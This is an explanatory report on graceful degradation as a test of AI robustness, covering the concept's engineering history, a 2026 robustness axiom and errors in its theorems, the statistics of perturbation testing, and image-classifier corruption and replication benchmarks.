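# Graceful degradation under admissible perturbations of tasks as a test of robust general capability

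## What it means for performance to degrade gracefully

Performance degrades gracefully when a fault or a change in working conditions reduces it only slightly. Engineers first used the phrase for computers that kept running, but more slowly, after a part broke. Researchers in artificial intelligence now apply the idea to tasks by rewording questions that a program answers well, or changing their numbers, and measuring how much worse the program does. The result is evidence of whether the program has the ability its score suggests. For example, if a program can work out how many apples Anna has left but fails when her name is changed to Omar, it has learned something narrower than subtraction.

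### From spacecraft computers to tasks

*A Multiprocessing Structure* (Alonso, Hopkins and Thaler, 1967) called graceful degradation a "new concept". Alonso and colleagues worked on guidance for the Apollo spacecraft and were thinking ahead to flights lasting years, on which some of a computer's electronic elements were bound to fail. The older remedy was to duplicate elements, which hides every failure until more elements fail than the duplicates can cover. The circuit then fails, and so does the whole system. They wanted a machine in which a failed circuit reduces the output without stopping it.

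Their design connects several small processors to one shared data line, and no processor is in charge. When a request for a job goes out on the line, every processor able to do that job adds it to its list of open requests. The first free processor to get a turn on the line accepts the job, and the others remove it from their lists. The processors also keep a record of which one is doing each job, so if one breaks down, another can restart its work. The spacecraft then loses only a fraction of its computing power. The designers remarked that the brain has this characteristic too.

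Three years later Hopkins (1970), in *A Fault-Tolerant Information Processing Concept for Space Vehicles*, found that most fault-tolerant computers on the market had hardly improved on decade-old designs. The exceptions had more than two processors and were designed to degrade gracefully. Engineers then began to quantify graceful degradation. Borgerson and Freitas (1975), in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, modelled four ways such a machine can still crash, including running out of resources. Beaudry (1978), in *Performance-Related Reliability Measures for Computing Systems*, developed measures that combine reliability with performance. Such measures are needed for a machine that has dropped to half speed, which neither "working" nor "failed" describes well.

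*Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) later gave an exact measure of the opposite of graceful degradation. It treats a system as *n* components, each either working or failed, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations in which the system still does its essential job, divided by *n*. A system that needs every component has one such combination and scores 0; Shelton and Koopman call it "brittle". A ten-component system with 512 such combinations scores 0.9. In their worked example, a lift's motor control stops at every floor when the software that chooses the next floor has failed, so passengers still arrive, but late. The measure records only whether the system is still useful, so a very slow lift counts the same as one in perfect order.

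Psychologists took up the comparison with machines in the same decade. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow proposed in 1975 that performance on a mental task depends on the resources, such as effort and memory, that a person gives it. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, describes the curve they drew. Below some minimum of resources, there is no performance. At the minimum, performance jumps to a base level, then climbs as resources grow, and finally levels off where the quality of the incoming data sets the limit. As a person withdraws resources, performance therefore holds steady at first, then declines gradually, and drops abruptly to nothing once resources fall below the minimum.

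In *Early Processing of Visual Information*, Marr (1975) proposed graceful degradation as one of four design principles for complex information-processing systems. It requires that poorer data still yield at least part of the answer. If a system can extract only a rough flat description from a drawing, that should be enough for a rough three-dimensional description of what the drawing depicts. Marr thought of this as a kind of continuity between successive stages of processing. Critics in the 1980s made a related complaint about expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. They called these programs brittle because a case slightly outside the rules could produce nonsense.

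The kind of change a system has to cope with has shifted over time. In the spacecraft, the machine loses a part but its job stays the same. In Marr's case, the machine works properly but its data are poor. In many current tests, the machine and the data are both sound and only the task changes, sometimes without becoming any harder. Changing a name in a maths problem should not lower performance at all, so "graceful" there describes how much loss a tester will accept. The engineering sense is also still in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from automotive and aviation testing the principle that robust systems degrade gracefully instead of failing abruptly, and applies it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using software tools.

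### A test with one hundred questions

Most of the systems in recent tests are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They write by making these predictions repeatedly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them.

A benchmark might consist of 100 school maths questions, each put to a model ten times because its answers to the same question can vary. The model's score on a question is the fraction of the ten answers that are right. A *task* is a question together with its marking rule. For a program that acts instead of answering, an environment such as a booking website replaces the question, and the rule scores what the program did. The *task distribution*, written μ, is the set of probabilities with which tasks are drawn for the test. Here each question has probability 1/100. Giving the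 fractions questions more weight would change the distribution and might change the model's average score.

A *perturbation*, Δ, is a rule for changing a task, such as "replace every name with another name". The *admissible family*, D, is the set of perturbations that a system must withstand for a claim of robustness to hold. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) gives paraphrases, noise in what the system observes, and mild shifts in how an environment behaves as typical members. Majumdar also requires that the changed task still belong to the family of tasks under discussion.

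Now suppose that two models each average 0.90 on the original questions. That is their *baseline score*. After a rewording, both average 0.84. The *drop* is the baseline score minus the score after the perturbation, so the average drop is 0.06 for both. The losses can still fall very differently:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score after rewording | 0.84 | 0.84 |
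| Where the loss falls | one answer in ten, on 60 questions | all ten answers, on 6 questions |
| Questions with a drop above 0.1 | 0 | 6 |

Two further numbers distinguish these models. The *slack*, ε, is the largest drop on a single task that still counts as slight, and the *failure share*, δ, is the fraction of tasks allowed to drop by more than that. With a slack of 0.1 and a failure share of 5%, Model A passes because its drops, though spread over many questions, are small, while Model B fails because it no longer answers six questions correctly.

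*Robustness* means keeping nearly the same performance under every perturbation in a stated admissible family. If Model A's performance holds up under rewording and new names but collapses when the sentences are reordered, the model is not robust to a family that contains all three perturbations, even if its average performance across them is high.

*Breadth* is another property. A model has it if it reaches a set level of performance on most tasks in a varied distribution. If the 100 maths questions were replaced with questions on law, chemistry, chess and cooking, a model that did well on most of them would have breadth. Majumdar objects that evaluations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system about as capable as a person in all areas, often substitute breadth of benchmark scores for generality. A high average over many subjects measures performance only on the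 questions as worded, so it doesn't show how the model would perform if they were reworded.

Robustness without a decent baseline is worth just as little. A model that gets every question wrong shows no drop under any perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues make the milder point that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, while a highly capable one can be unreliable. Showing robust general capability therefore requires breadth, a good baseline score and small drops together.

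### Three choices behind every result

A tester has to decide which changes to a task are admissible, how to measure the drop in performance, and how to check that the changed tasks are valid. Much of the disagreement over particular experiments is about one of these decisions.

Consider the question "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3 eggs. How many unbroken eggs does she have?" The answer is 21. An *answer-preserving* perturbation changes the question without changing that answer, such as by replacing Anna with Omar, rewording the sentences, or adding that the eggs are brown. Ideally, accuracy should not drop at all under such perturbations, and a large drop is hard to excuse.

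Other changes alter the answer but not the method. With 5 boxes of 8 eggs and 7 broken, the solver still multiplies and then subtracts, and gets 33. Again, a competent solver's performance should barely drop, provided the arithmetic is no harder. With 417 boxes of 38 eggs, a drop might show only that long multiplication is error-prone.

A very small edit can also change the method. If Anna breaks 3 eggs *in each box*, the solver has to subtract first and then multiply, and the answer is 12. A model that replies 21 has probably used the familiar method despite the new wording. But an edit that changes the method may also make the problem harder, and then even an excellent solver's score will fall. Such edits are appropriate for testing whether a model works from what the problem says, but not for testing whether it tolerates rephrasing.

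The drop in performance can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy after the perturbation by baseline accuracy and cap the result at 1, so that an improvement counts as no loss. A fall from 0.90 to 0.84 gives a ratio of 0.93, while a fall from 0.20 to 0.14, also a drop of 0.06, gives 0.70. Differences make weak systems look more robust than they are, because these systems have little accuracy to lose, but ratios can make their small losses look large. It helps to report the baseline score with either measure.

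Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a tester asks each of the 100 questions once in each form. With the rewording, ten right answers become wrong and four wrong answers become right, a net drop of six points. A fair coin tossed fourteen times splits ten to four or more unevenly about 18% of the time, so the rewording may have had no effect. Asking the unchanged questions repeatedly shows how much the score varies without any rewording.

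Some perturbations also vary in *severity*, which is their strength on a stated scale, such as the number of misspelled words in a question. Testing at several severities shows whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly, which a single measurement cannot show.

Mistakes in the decision about validity are easy to miss. Suppose a rewording of the egg problem reads "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3 of them." A reader may reasonably take "them" to mean the boxes and answer 6, which will be marked wrong if the answer key still has 21. If six of the 100 changed questions have such a flaw, the score can drop six points without any fault in the model. Testers can compute new answers by program, or have people solve the changed questions without seeing the key. People cost more, but they can catch ambiguous wording that a program would miss.

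### Answers seen in training

Benchmarks are often published on the web, which also supplies much of the text used to train language models. *Training-data contamination* occurs when test items appear in the training text. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer it has seen without solving the problem, and its baseline score then overstates its ability.

Perturbed questions can test for memorization, but some changes reveal more than others. A model that has memorized "21" for the egg problem can recognize the story after a light rewording and still be right, so a small drop in accuracy under answer-preserving changes is weak evidence against memorization. Changing the numbers is a better test because it makes the memorized answer wrong. Even then, a drop could come from a memorized answer, a real but fragile method, or something else. Entirely new questions of the same kind and difficulty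 help because memorizing the old benchmark gives little advantage on them, but they stay new only until someone publishes them and a later model trains on them.

### Where the evidence comes from

After a formal statement of robustness, this report covers eight groups of experiments, each of which tests a different part of this scheme. Photographs come first because researchers can set the severity of a blur exactly, and can also collect new pictures by the original procedure, which changes the test without altering any image. School maths problems can serve as templates in which a program fills in new names or new numbers and computes the correct answer, so researchers can test the two kinds of change separately. Reworded and cluttered questions raise the issue of severity again, because language has no obvious unit for it. The competition maths experiments focus on small edits that change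 the solution, where a drop in performance is hardest to interpret.

Software agents raise the engineers' original concern, that a component may stop working in the middle of a job. Go is included because opponents can search for a program's weak spots. An ordinary tester only samples, so a program with an excellent average record can still perform much worse in some situations. False-belief stories, in which a character has not seen something that the reader knows, come from psychologists' work with children. They raise the question of what one failed variant shows about an ability that nobody can observe directly. Breadth scores serve as a contrast, since a system can do well on them even if no one has changed any of the tasks.

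## A formal version: the robustness axiom of 2026

The slack and the failure share that separated Model A from Model B come from a definition that Majumdar published in January 2026. Majumdar asked whether "artificial general intelligence" has an exact meaning and first rejected three popular one-sentence definitions. "Human-level intelligence" is too vague because nobody has specified which humans, which tasks or how much time. "Able to solve any problem" includes problems that no program can solve, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with a theorem that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every pattern that data could follow, so a method that does well on some patterns must do badly on others.

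Majumdar's replacement is a set of nine axioms, all of which an agent (any system that takes in observations and acts) must satisfy. Five are core: breadth, adaptivity (becoming competent at a task after limited practice on it), transfer (doing better on new tasks because of earlier ones), compositionality (coping with two tasks joined together, given competence at each) and robustness. The other four concern autonomy, tool use, well-judged confidence and obedience to constraints. Graceful degradation is part of the robustness axiom, which makes little sense without the breadth axiom.

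### Breadth and robustness in symbols

Write τ for a task, A for the agent and B for its budget, which limits computing, memory, practice, time and calls to outside tools. Π(τ, A; B) is the score that the agent would average on the task over endlessly many runs within that budget, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the probability that a task drawn from the distribution μ meets the condition in brackets. The breadth axiom, G1, is then

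P( Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ_br

Here θ is a pass mark and δ_br is the share of tasks on which the agent may miss it. With θ = 0.8 and δ_br = 0.1, the agent must average at least 0.8 on at least 90% of tasks.

The robustness axiom, G5, applies to every perturbation Δ in the admissible family D:

P( Π(Δ(τ), A; B) ≥ Π(τ, A; B) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Δ(τ) is the changed task. The same τ appears on both sides, so the axiom compares each question with its own reworded version, then counts how many questions lost too many marks. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a rewording may lower the score by more than a tenth of the marks on at most one question in twenty. Every other perturbation in D must meet the same limit separately.

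The axiom lets the tester choose the perturbations, D, and the tolerated drop in score, ε. A perturbation may change a task's answer or difficulty, so a problem about 4 boxes of 6 eggs may become one about 417 boxes of 38. If D contains only the rule "change nothing", every agent passes. Majumdar requires only that ε not be negative, and at ε = 1 every agent also passes, because no score can fall by more than 1.

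### The agent that always scores zero

An agent that gets everything wrong scores 0 with or without perturbation, so the condition in G5 becomes 0 ≥ 0 − ε, which is always true. The agent therefore satisfies G5 for every family of perturbations and every task distribution, even at the strictest possible tolerances. Majumdar's list of parameters includes a performance threshold for robustness, which could have excluded this agent, but G5 never uses it. In the full bundle, G1 excludes the agent as long as θ is above 0.

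Weak agents get the same unearned advantage to a lesser degree. Since no score can go below 0, a task with a baseline score of ε or less can never count as a failure. At ε = 0.1, an agent that answers each question correctly one time in ten could lose that ability completely and still pass.

This happens with real models too. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of nonsense words in front of exam questions and measured how much each question's score changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the scores of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 changed by an average of only 1.0 percentage point, the least of any model without reasoning. But it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly before the words were added, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such steadiness may only reflect how little room the scores had to fall.

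A developer could even turn a fail into a pass by making a model worse. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on every original question and 0.70 on every reworded one, so it fails at ε = 0.1. If retraining lowers its score on each original to 0.78 and leaves the rewordings at 0.70, the model passes because the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08.

The axiom also does not detect errors that were present before the tasks were changed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, constructs a set of 100 items in which each item has the same expected loss under two conditions, and for ten of them that loss is 0.8. Any statistic computed from the changes is the same as for a set without those ten items. Someone about to rely on the system therefore needs its actual scores on the changed tasks as well as the drops in score.

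### Average drops and failing tasks

Models A and B had the same average drop, yet only Model A passed, so an average drop doesn't settle whether an agent satisfies G5. Passing does put a ceiling on the average drop, though. At most a share δ of tasks can lose as much as 1, and all the others lose at most ε, so the average drop is at most

δ + (1 − δ)ε

which is 0.109 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. An agent that loses nearly eleven points on average may therefore satisfy the axiom, while another that loses only five, by going from always right to always wrong on 5% of the questions, does not. Going the other way, from an average to a verdict, is harder still, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

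Zhang and colleagues found a good deal of such hiding. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, gpt-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average when the made-up words came first, but the tenth of questions that suffered most lost 26.2 points on average. Suppose that adding one of these strings, chosen at random, counts as a single perturbation. Then at least 18% of the questions in the worst tenth must have lost more than the slack of 0.1, since even if those questions lost everything and the rest lost 0.1 each, the average would be 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.262. Taking the estimate at face value, at least 1.8% of all the questions exceeded the slack, so gpt-5.4 fails at δ = 0.01. These figures don't settle whether it passes at δ = 0.05, or whether gpt-5.5, whose worst tenth lost 10.0 points on average, passes at either tolerance.

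Gains on some questions often cancelled losses on others in that experiment. Across its 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, Reynolds found a median net change of 0.68 points, up or down, while the typical movement of a single question was 6.78 points. A tester who saw only the averages would have missed most of this movement. The pairings share questions and related models, so they are not 32 independent confirmations.

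In an appendix, Majumdar gives a variant of the axiom, G5′, that bounds the expected loss instead of the share of failing tasks. Majumdar presents the alternative bundles as equivalent, but they are not if the expectation is an average over tasks. The agent that loses everything on 5% of questions has an average drop of 0.05, so it meets a bound of 0.1 on the average but fails G5 at δ = 0.01. G5′ also covers only perturbations that leave the distribution of each observation unchanged. The wording of a written question is the observation, so G5′ excludes paraphrases, which Majumdar elsewhere lists first among typical perturbations.

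### Twenty perturbations that each break five questions

Suppose there are twenty lists of replacement names for the 100 school maths questions. Under the first list, the agent fails questions 1 to 5 and answers the rest as before. Under the second, it fails questions 6 to 10, and so on up to question 100. Each list causes the agent to fail 5% of the questions, so at δ = 0.05 it satisfies G5 for all twenty lists, even though it fails each question under at least one list.

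This result follows because G5 requires only that most tasks hold up under each perturbation taken separately, so different perturbations may break different tasks. A stricter condition would require most tasks to hold up under all the perturbations. With *k* perturbations, the share of tasks that at least one of them breaks can reach *k* times δ. A tester who uses twenty perturbations and wants to keep that share to 5% must therefore limit each perturbation to breaking 0.25% of tasks, unless the failures are known to overlap.

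Much of the research on image classifiers applies the strict standard to each picture. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, compare the usual definitions. Under adversarial robustness, a picture passes only if the program correctly labels it and every sufficiently similar picture. Nobody can check this by trying every similar picture, because even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ of them. Probabilistic robustness requires only that the fraction of similar pictures the program mislabels stay below a tolerance. A 2022 conference paper reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends training for this weaker property, as a compromise between good average performance and protection against the worst case.

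In the example with names, the agent answers each question wrongly for one list of names in twenty. Every question therefore fails the adversarial standard, which allows no failures, but passes the probabilistic one at a tolerance of 5%. Which standard matters depends on who chooses the names. If the names are random, the agent gets 95% of the questions right. An opponent who looks for a bad list each time, as players have looked for weaknesses in Go programs, can reduce that to zero.

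G5 can also represent the opponent's case, but only through the choice of D. A perturbation is any rule that turns tasks into tasks, and "give each question the names that break it" is such a rule. If the tester includes this rule in D, G5 fails for the agent. So two testers can agree on all twenty lists of names and still disagree about the agent, because one of them also allows the list to depend on the question.

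The axiom also handles severity only through D, because it applies the same slack, ε, to all perturbations. Suppose an agent loses nothing with up to three misspelled words in a question, and everything with four. It passes if D stops at three and fails if D includes four. Majumdar writes that G5 "formalizes graceful degradation", but this agent can pass even though its performance collapses at the fourth misspelling. To capture a gradual decline, a tester could let ε grow with severity, for example by allowing a drop of 0.02 for each misspelling. The agent would then fail at four misspelled words, where the permitted drop is 0.08.

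### What breadth and robustness give together

Together, G1 and G5 guarantee that the agent scores at least θ − ε on the perturbed tasks, except on a share of at most δ_br + δ. The agent misses the pass mark θ on a share of at most δ_br of the original tasks, and it loses more than the slack ε on a share of at most δ. On every other task, it starts at θ or higher and loses at most ε. With θ = 0.8, δ_br = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the agent scores at least 0.7 on at least 85% of the reworded questions.

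Breadth sometimes implies a weak kind of robustness. Suppose a program generates maths questions and draws each name from a list of fifty, all equally likely. The perturbation replaces each name with the next on the list, and the last with the first. Every question changes, but the distribution of questions stays the same. G1 therefore holds for the changed questions too, so the agent scores at least θ on all but a share δ_br of them. Since no original score was above 1, the score on any changed question that reaches θ has dropped by at most 1 − θ. G1 alone therefore implies G5 for this perturbation, with slack 1 − θ and failure share δ_br. For an agent that reaches 0.9 on 95% of tasks, the slack is 0.1 and the failure share is 5%. With a pass mark of 0.6, the slack is 0.4, and few testers would consider a drop that large slight.

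Average scores don't reveal the effect of perturbations of this sort. Suppose the agent answers every question correctly except those about Omar, one name in fifty. It averages 98% both before and after the names move along the list, because 2% of the questions are still about Omar, though not the same ones. The average drop is zero for any agent under any perturbation that leaves the distribution of questions unchanged. Only a question-by-question comparison shows that the name matters.

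Most perturbations shift the distribution somewhat, for example towards longer sentences. If the shift changes the probability of every set of tasks by at most η, then at most a share δ_br + η of the changed tasks falls below the pass mark, and the free robustness still holds with this larger failure share. Breadth over questions in many wordings is therefore already some evidence of tolerance to wording, but it is no evidence about kinds of wording that the original distribution hardly contains.

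### How many runs and how many tasks

Π is an average over infinitely many runs, but a tester has only a few. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its runs at every task, whatever the wording, has a true drop of zero on every task. If the tester runs each version once, however, the agent gets the original right and the rewording wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of tasks. On those tasks, its success rate seems to fall from 100% to 0%. Just as many tasks seem to improve, so the average change stays near zero. But G5 counts only the losses, so the agent appears to fail badly at δ = 0.05.

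A few repetitions don't fix this. The table gives the share of tasks on which the same agent's performance would appear to drop by more than 0.1 purely by chance.

| Runs of each version | Apparent failures at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

The share rises at first because one run of each version can show only a complete reversal, while with ten runs a difference of two answers exceeds the slack. An agent that succeeds on 99% of its runs needs far fewer repeated runs, since one run of each version gives false failures on only about 1% of tasks.

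Real agents are often nearer to the unlucky case. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested six combinations of a language model and its controlling software on the same 500 programming tasks ten times, at two settings of the randomness in the models' output. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because of rounding and the way servers group requests. One combination solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. It would therefore have mixed results on about 37% of tasks, any of which can produce a false drop.

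Zhang and colleagues estimated how large an effect chance alone would produce. They asked each question 20 times without the added words and 20 times with them. They then drew simulated "before" and "after" groups from the unperturbed answers only, computed the same statistics, and subtracted the result from what they had observed. A tester of G5 can likewise split the runs on unchanged questions into two halves and count the questions whose scores seem to drop from one half to the other. Reynolds warns that picking out the worst questions and measuring their loss on the same runs exaggerates the loss, because those questions were selected partly through bad luck. Selecting on half of the runs and measuring on the other half avoids this.

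The number of tasks matters separately. Suppose a tester draws *n* tasks at random from μ, runs each often enough to know its drop, and finds none above the slack. If the true share of failing tasks were δ, a clean result would have probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. For this to be no more than 5%, *n* has to be about 3/δ: 59 tasks for a failure share of 5%, and 299 for 1%. A clean result on 100 random questions supports a failure share of about 3%, and no less. (If the claim concerns only those 100 questions, there is nothing to extrapolate and this calculation doesn't apply.)

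When a few tasks do fail, the upper bound on the failure rate rises quickly. Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that tolerates defects in at most 3% of the memos that its AI system drafts and its lawyers check. With one defect in 200 memos, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%, so the claim that it meets the 3% limit stands. With two defects, the upper bound is 3.11%, and Reynolds counts the claim as unresolved. With 18, even the lower bound is 5.90%, and the claim is defeated. The same three verdicts are possible when tasks fail under G5.

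A family of twenty perturbations doesn't need a larger sample than a single one if the tester accepts G5 only when all twenty come out clean. If the axiom is false, at least one perturbation breaks too many tasks. That perturbation has less than a 5% chance of looking clean, so the chance that all twenty do is also below 5%. A tester who tries twenty and then makes claims only for the clean ones can have more than a 5% chance of making a false claim.

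The two requirements multiply. Supporting a failure share of δ = 0.01 at a slack of 0.1 for one perturbation takes about 300 tasks in two versions, with 200 runs of each version. That is 120,000 runs, twice as many as Bjarnason and colleagues collected in their whole study. Even then, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would show one or two false failures, so a 1% failure share is very hard to establish for such agents.

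### Errors in the theorems

Several of the theorems Majumdar derives from the axioms are wrong as stated. According to Theorem 6.5, "Impossibility of Universal Robustness", G5 fails if some perturbation in D lowers the agent's performance by more than ε on a set of tasks with positive probability, however small. In the proof, Majumdar notes that the share of tasks that hold up is at most 1 − *s*, where *s* is the probability of that set, and that this is less than 1. He then uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only when δ = 0, although his own conventions place every δ strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if performance drops by more than ε on 1% of tasks and δ = 0.05, then 99% of tasks hold up and the axiom requires only 95%, so G5 is satisfied.

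The right condition for failure is *s* > δ. With that repair the theorem is true, but it only repeats the definition of G5.

Let D contain every possible rule for turning tasks into tasks. One such rule replaces every task with the one on which the agent does worst. To satisfy G5 against this rule, the agent must score within ε of its worst score on all but a share δ of tasks. Any agent that does so also satisfies G5 against every other rule, since no replacement task can give a lower score than the worst one. Robustness to every rule is therefore possible, but only for an agent that is about equally good, or equally bad, at nearly all its tasks, such as one that always scores zero.

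Theorem 6.2 is about changes in the task distribution. Suppose the agent misses the pass mark on at least one task. Majumdar mixes a little of that task into μ, giving it a weight η and shrinking everything else in proportion. If η is larger than δ_br, the agent fails on too many tasks and G1 no longer holds. The argument is sound up to this point, but Majumdar then concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes of the distribution can destroy the property. That doesn't follow, because η had to exceed δ_br.

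How far the task distribution can safely change depends on how much of the tolerance the agent has already used. Suppose the agent misses the pass mark on 2% of tasks and δ_br is 5%. A new distribution that changes the probability of every set of tasks by at most three percentage points can raise the failures to at most 5%, so G1 still holds. An arbitrarily small shift can break G1 only if the agent has no tolerance left. A lemma in the paper's appendix correctly states that a tiny shift can make the set of failures slightly more probable, but its probability may still not exceed δ_br. The same reasoning applies to G5. If a rewording breaks 2% of tasks and δ is 5%, G5 still holds under any change of distribution within the same three points.

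Statistical testing remains useful despite Theorem 6.6, in which Majumdar argues that no finite number of observed tasks can settle whether an agent satisfies the axioms for every possible μ. The proof compares a distribution on which the agent passes with one that gives a failing task a weight slightly above δ_br, and notes that *n* draws may all miss that task. The probability of this is about (1 − δ_br)ⁿ, but the proof works only if this probability is 1. At a tolerance of 5%, it falls to about one in twenty after 59 tasks. Still, no modest sample can distinguish a failing share of 4.9% from one of 5.1%, so Reynolds's verdict of "unresolved" is the right one in such cases.

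According to Theorem 7.1, no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent satisfies the axioms. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that can run forever. But if agents have a fixed budget and the benchmark has finitely many tasks, a program could in principle simulate every course each run might take and compute all the scores exactly. This would be extremely slow, but it would decide whether any agent satisfies the axioms, so the theorem cannot hold in that case.

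### Stating a complete claim

Majumdar concludes that a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, their distribution μ, the admissible family D, the scoring and the budget. This conclusion doesn't depend on any of the faulty proofs, because it follows from the form of G5. Suppose a rewording causes an agent to get questions about fractions wrong but doesn't affect its other answers. At δ = 0.05, the agent passes if fractions make up 4% of the test, but the same agent with the same rewording fails if they make up 10%. Changing D can also reverse a verdict.

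The budget matters in practice. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, which takes more computation, the average loss in its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4.

A complete claim might therefore read: "On questions drawn evenly from this set of school problems, with up to 500 words of working allowed, replacing the names with others from this list lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of questions." This wording makes it clear that the claim doesn't cover new numbers or a set of problems with more fractions.

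## Corrupted photographs and re-collected test sets

Researchers first separated robustness from baseline score on a large scale with image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a photograph. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and throne. A classifier's error rate is the percentage of test photographs for which its first choice of class is wrong. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image every time, so testers don't need the many repeated runs that a language model can require.

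### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by corrupting ImageNet's standard test photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise (like the grain in a photo taken in poor light), blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Classifiers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, so that the test measures how well they handle corruptions they haven't seen.

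Some corruptions do far more damage than others. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, mislabels 43.5% of the clean photographs. Its average error over the five severities is 88.6% with Gaussian noise, which adds random grain to every pixel, but only 56.5% with changes in brightness. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's summed error by AlexNet's:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

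Here E₁ is the error at the mildest severity and E₅ is the error at the strongest. The mean corruption error is the average of this corruption error over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can achieve a low corruption error just by being more accurate on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative corruption error, which subtracts each classifier's clean error from every term and so compares how many points each one loses. With Gaussian noise, the two measures disagree about ResNet-50, a design from 2015:

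| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean photographs | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error with Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Points lost | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 80% | 62% |

ResNet-50's corruption error is 70.9 / 88.6, or 80%, clearly better than AlexNet's, but its relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%, which is slightly worse. Over all 15 corruptions, the two figures are 76.7% and 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher clean accuracy explained most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, and that robustness had barely changed. Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative corruption error of 80.1%.

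The relative measure counts percentage points lost, though, which favors AlexNet because its clean accuracy is lower. ResNet-50 lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than AlexNet did. To tell whether robustness changed, a tester needs to know how much accuracy a classifier with a given baseline score would normally lose.

Both measures also add up the five severities, which hides any sudden collapse. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy get the same corruption error if one loses 10 points at every severity and the other loses nothing at the first four and 50 points at the fifth.

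### New photographs by the old recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs instead of altering existing ones, repeating the procedure that had produced the originals. Developers had been tuning classifiers on the same test photographs for almost a decade, and the researchers wanted to know whether the classifiers would score as well on new ones.

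The researchers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had also supplied ImageNet, and kept to uploads from a similar period. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the fraction who selected it was its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original test photographs, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies were distributed like the originals', then checked the labels by hand. The resulting 10,000 pictures make up ImageNetV2.

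Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most classifiers. The best one went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point either way. Yet the classifiers stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line predicted their new scores well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Later classifiers gained 1.11 points on the new test for each point they gained on the old one. If developers had merely fitted their classifiers to the old test, the later ones should have gained less on the new test than on the old. This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, although Recht and colleagues note that tuning could still have inflated every score on the old test by a similar amount.

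In terms of the robustness axiom, ImageNetV2 changes the task distribution, μ, but does not perturb individual tasks. Its new pictures aren't paired with old ones, so a tester can compute the average drop in performance but can't count how many pictures had a drop larger than the slack.

The size of the drop also depends heavily on how the pictures are chosen. Recht and colleagues used the same candidates to make a second test set from pictures that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and a third from the pictures selected most often in each class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the second set and 2.1 points above it on the third. Average accuracy varied by up to about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them had correct labels.

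Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a fault in the matching of selection frequencies. They compare it to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds two-headed coins and another holds fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads every time. These have the same record as the two-headed coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

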